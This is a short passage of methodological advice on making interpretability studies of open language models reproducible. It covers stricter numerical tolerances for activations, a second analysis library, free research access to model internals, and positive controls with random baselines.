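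An interpretability study usually runs one process on fixed text, so load and routing hardly matter. The numerical comparison matters more, and its pass mark should be stricter, because a difference too small to change the answer can still alter the activations. The second setup can be another analysis library running the same checkpoint. For researchers without enough GPUs, Michaelov and colleagues suggest the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart, which give free access to the internal states of widely used open models. None of the eight checks tests the interpretability method, so the study also needs a positive control and a random baseline. If the behaviour first appeared on a commercial endpoint, the researcher should reproduce it on the local copy before looking for its cause there.
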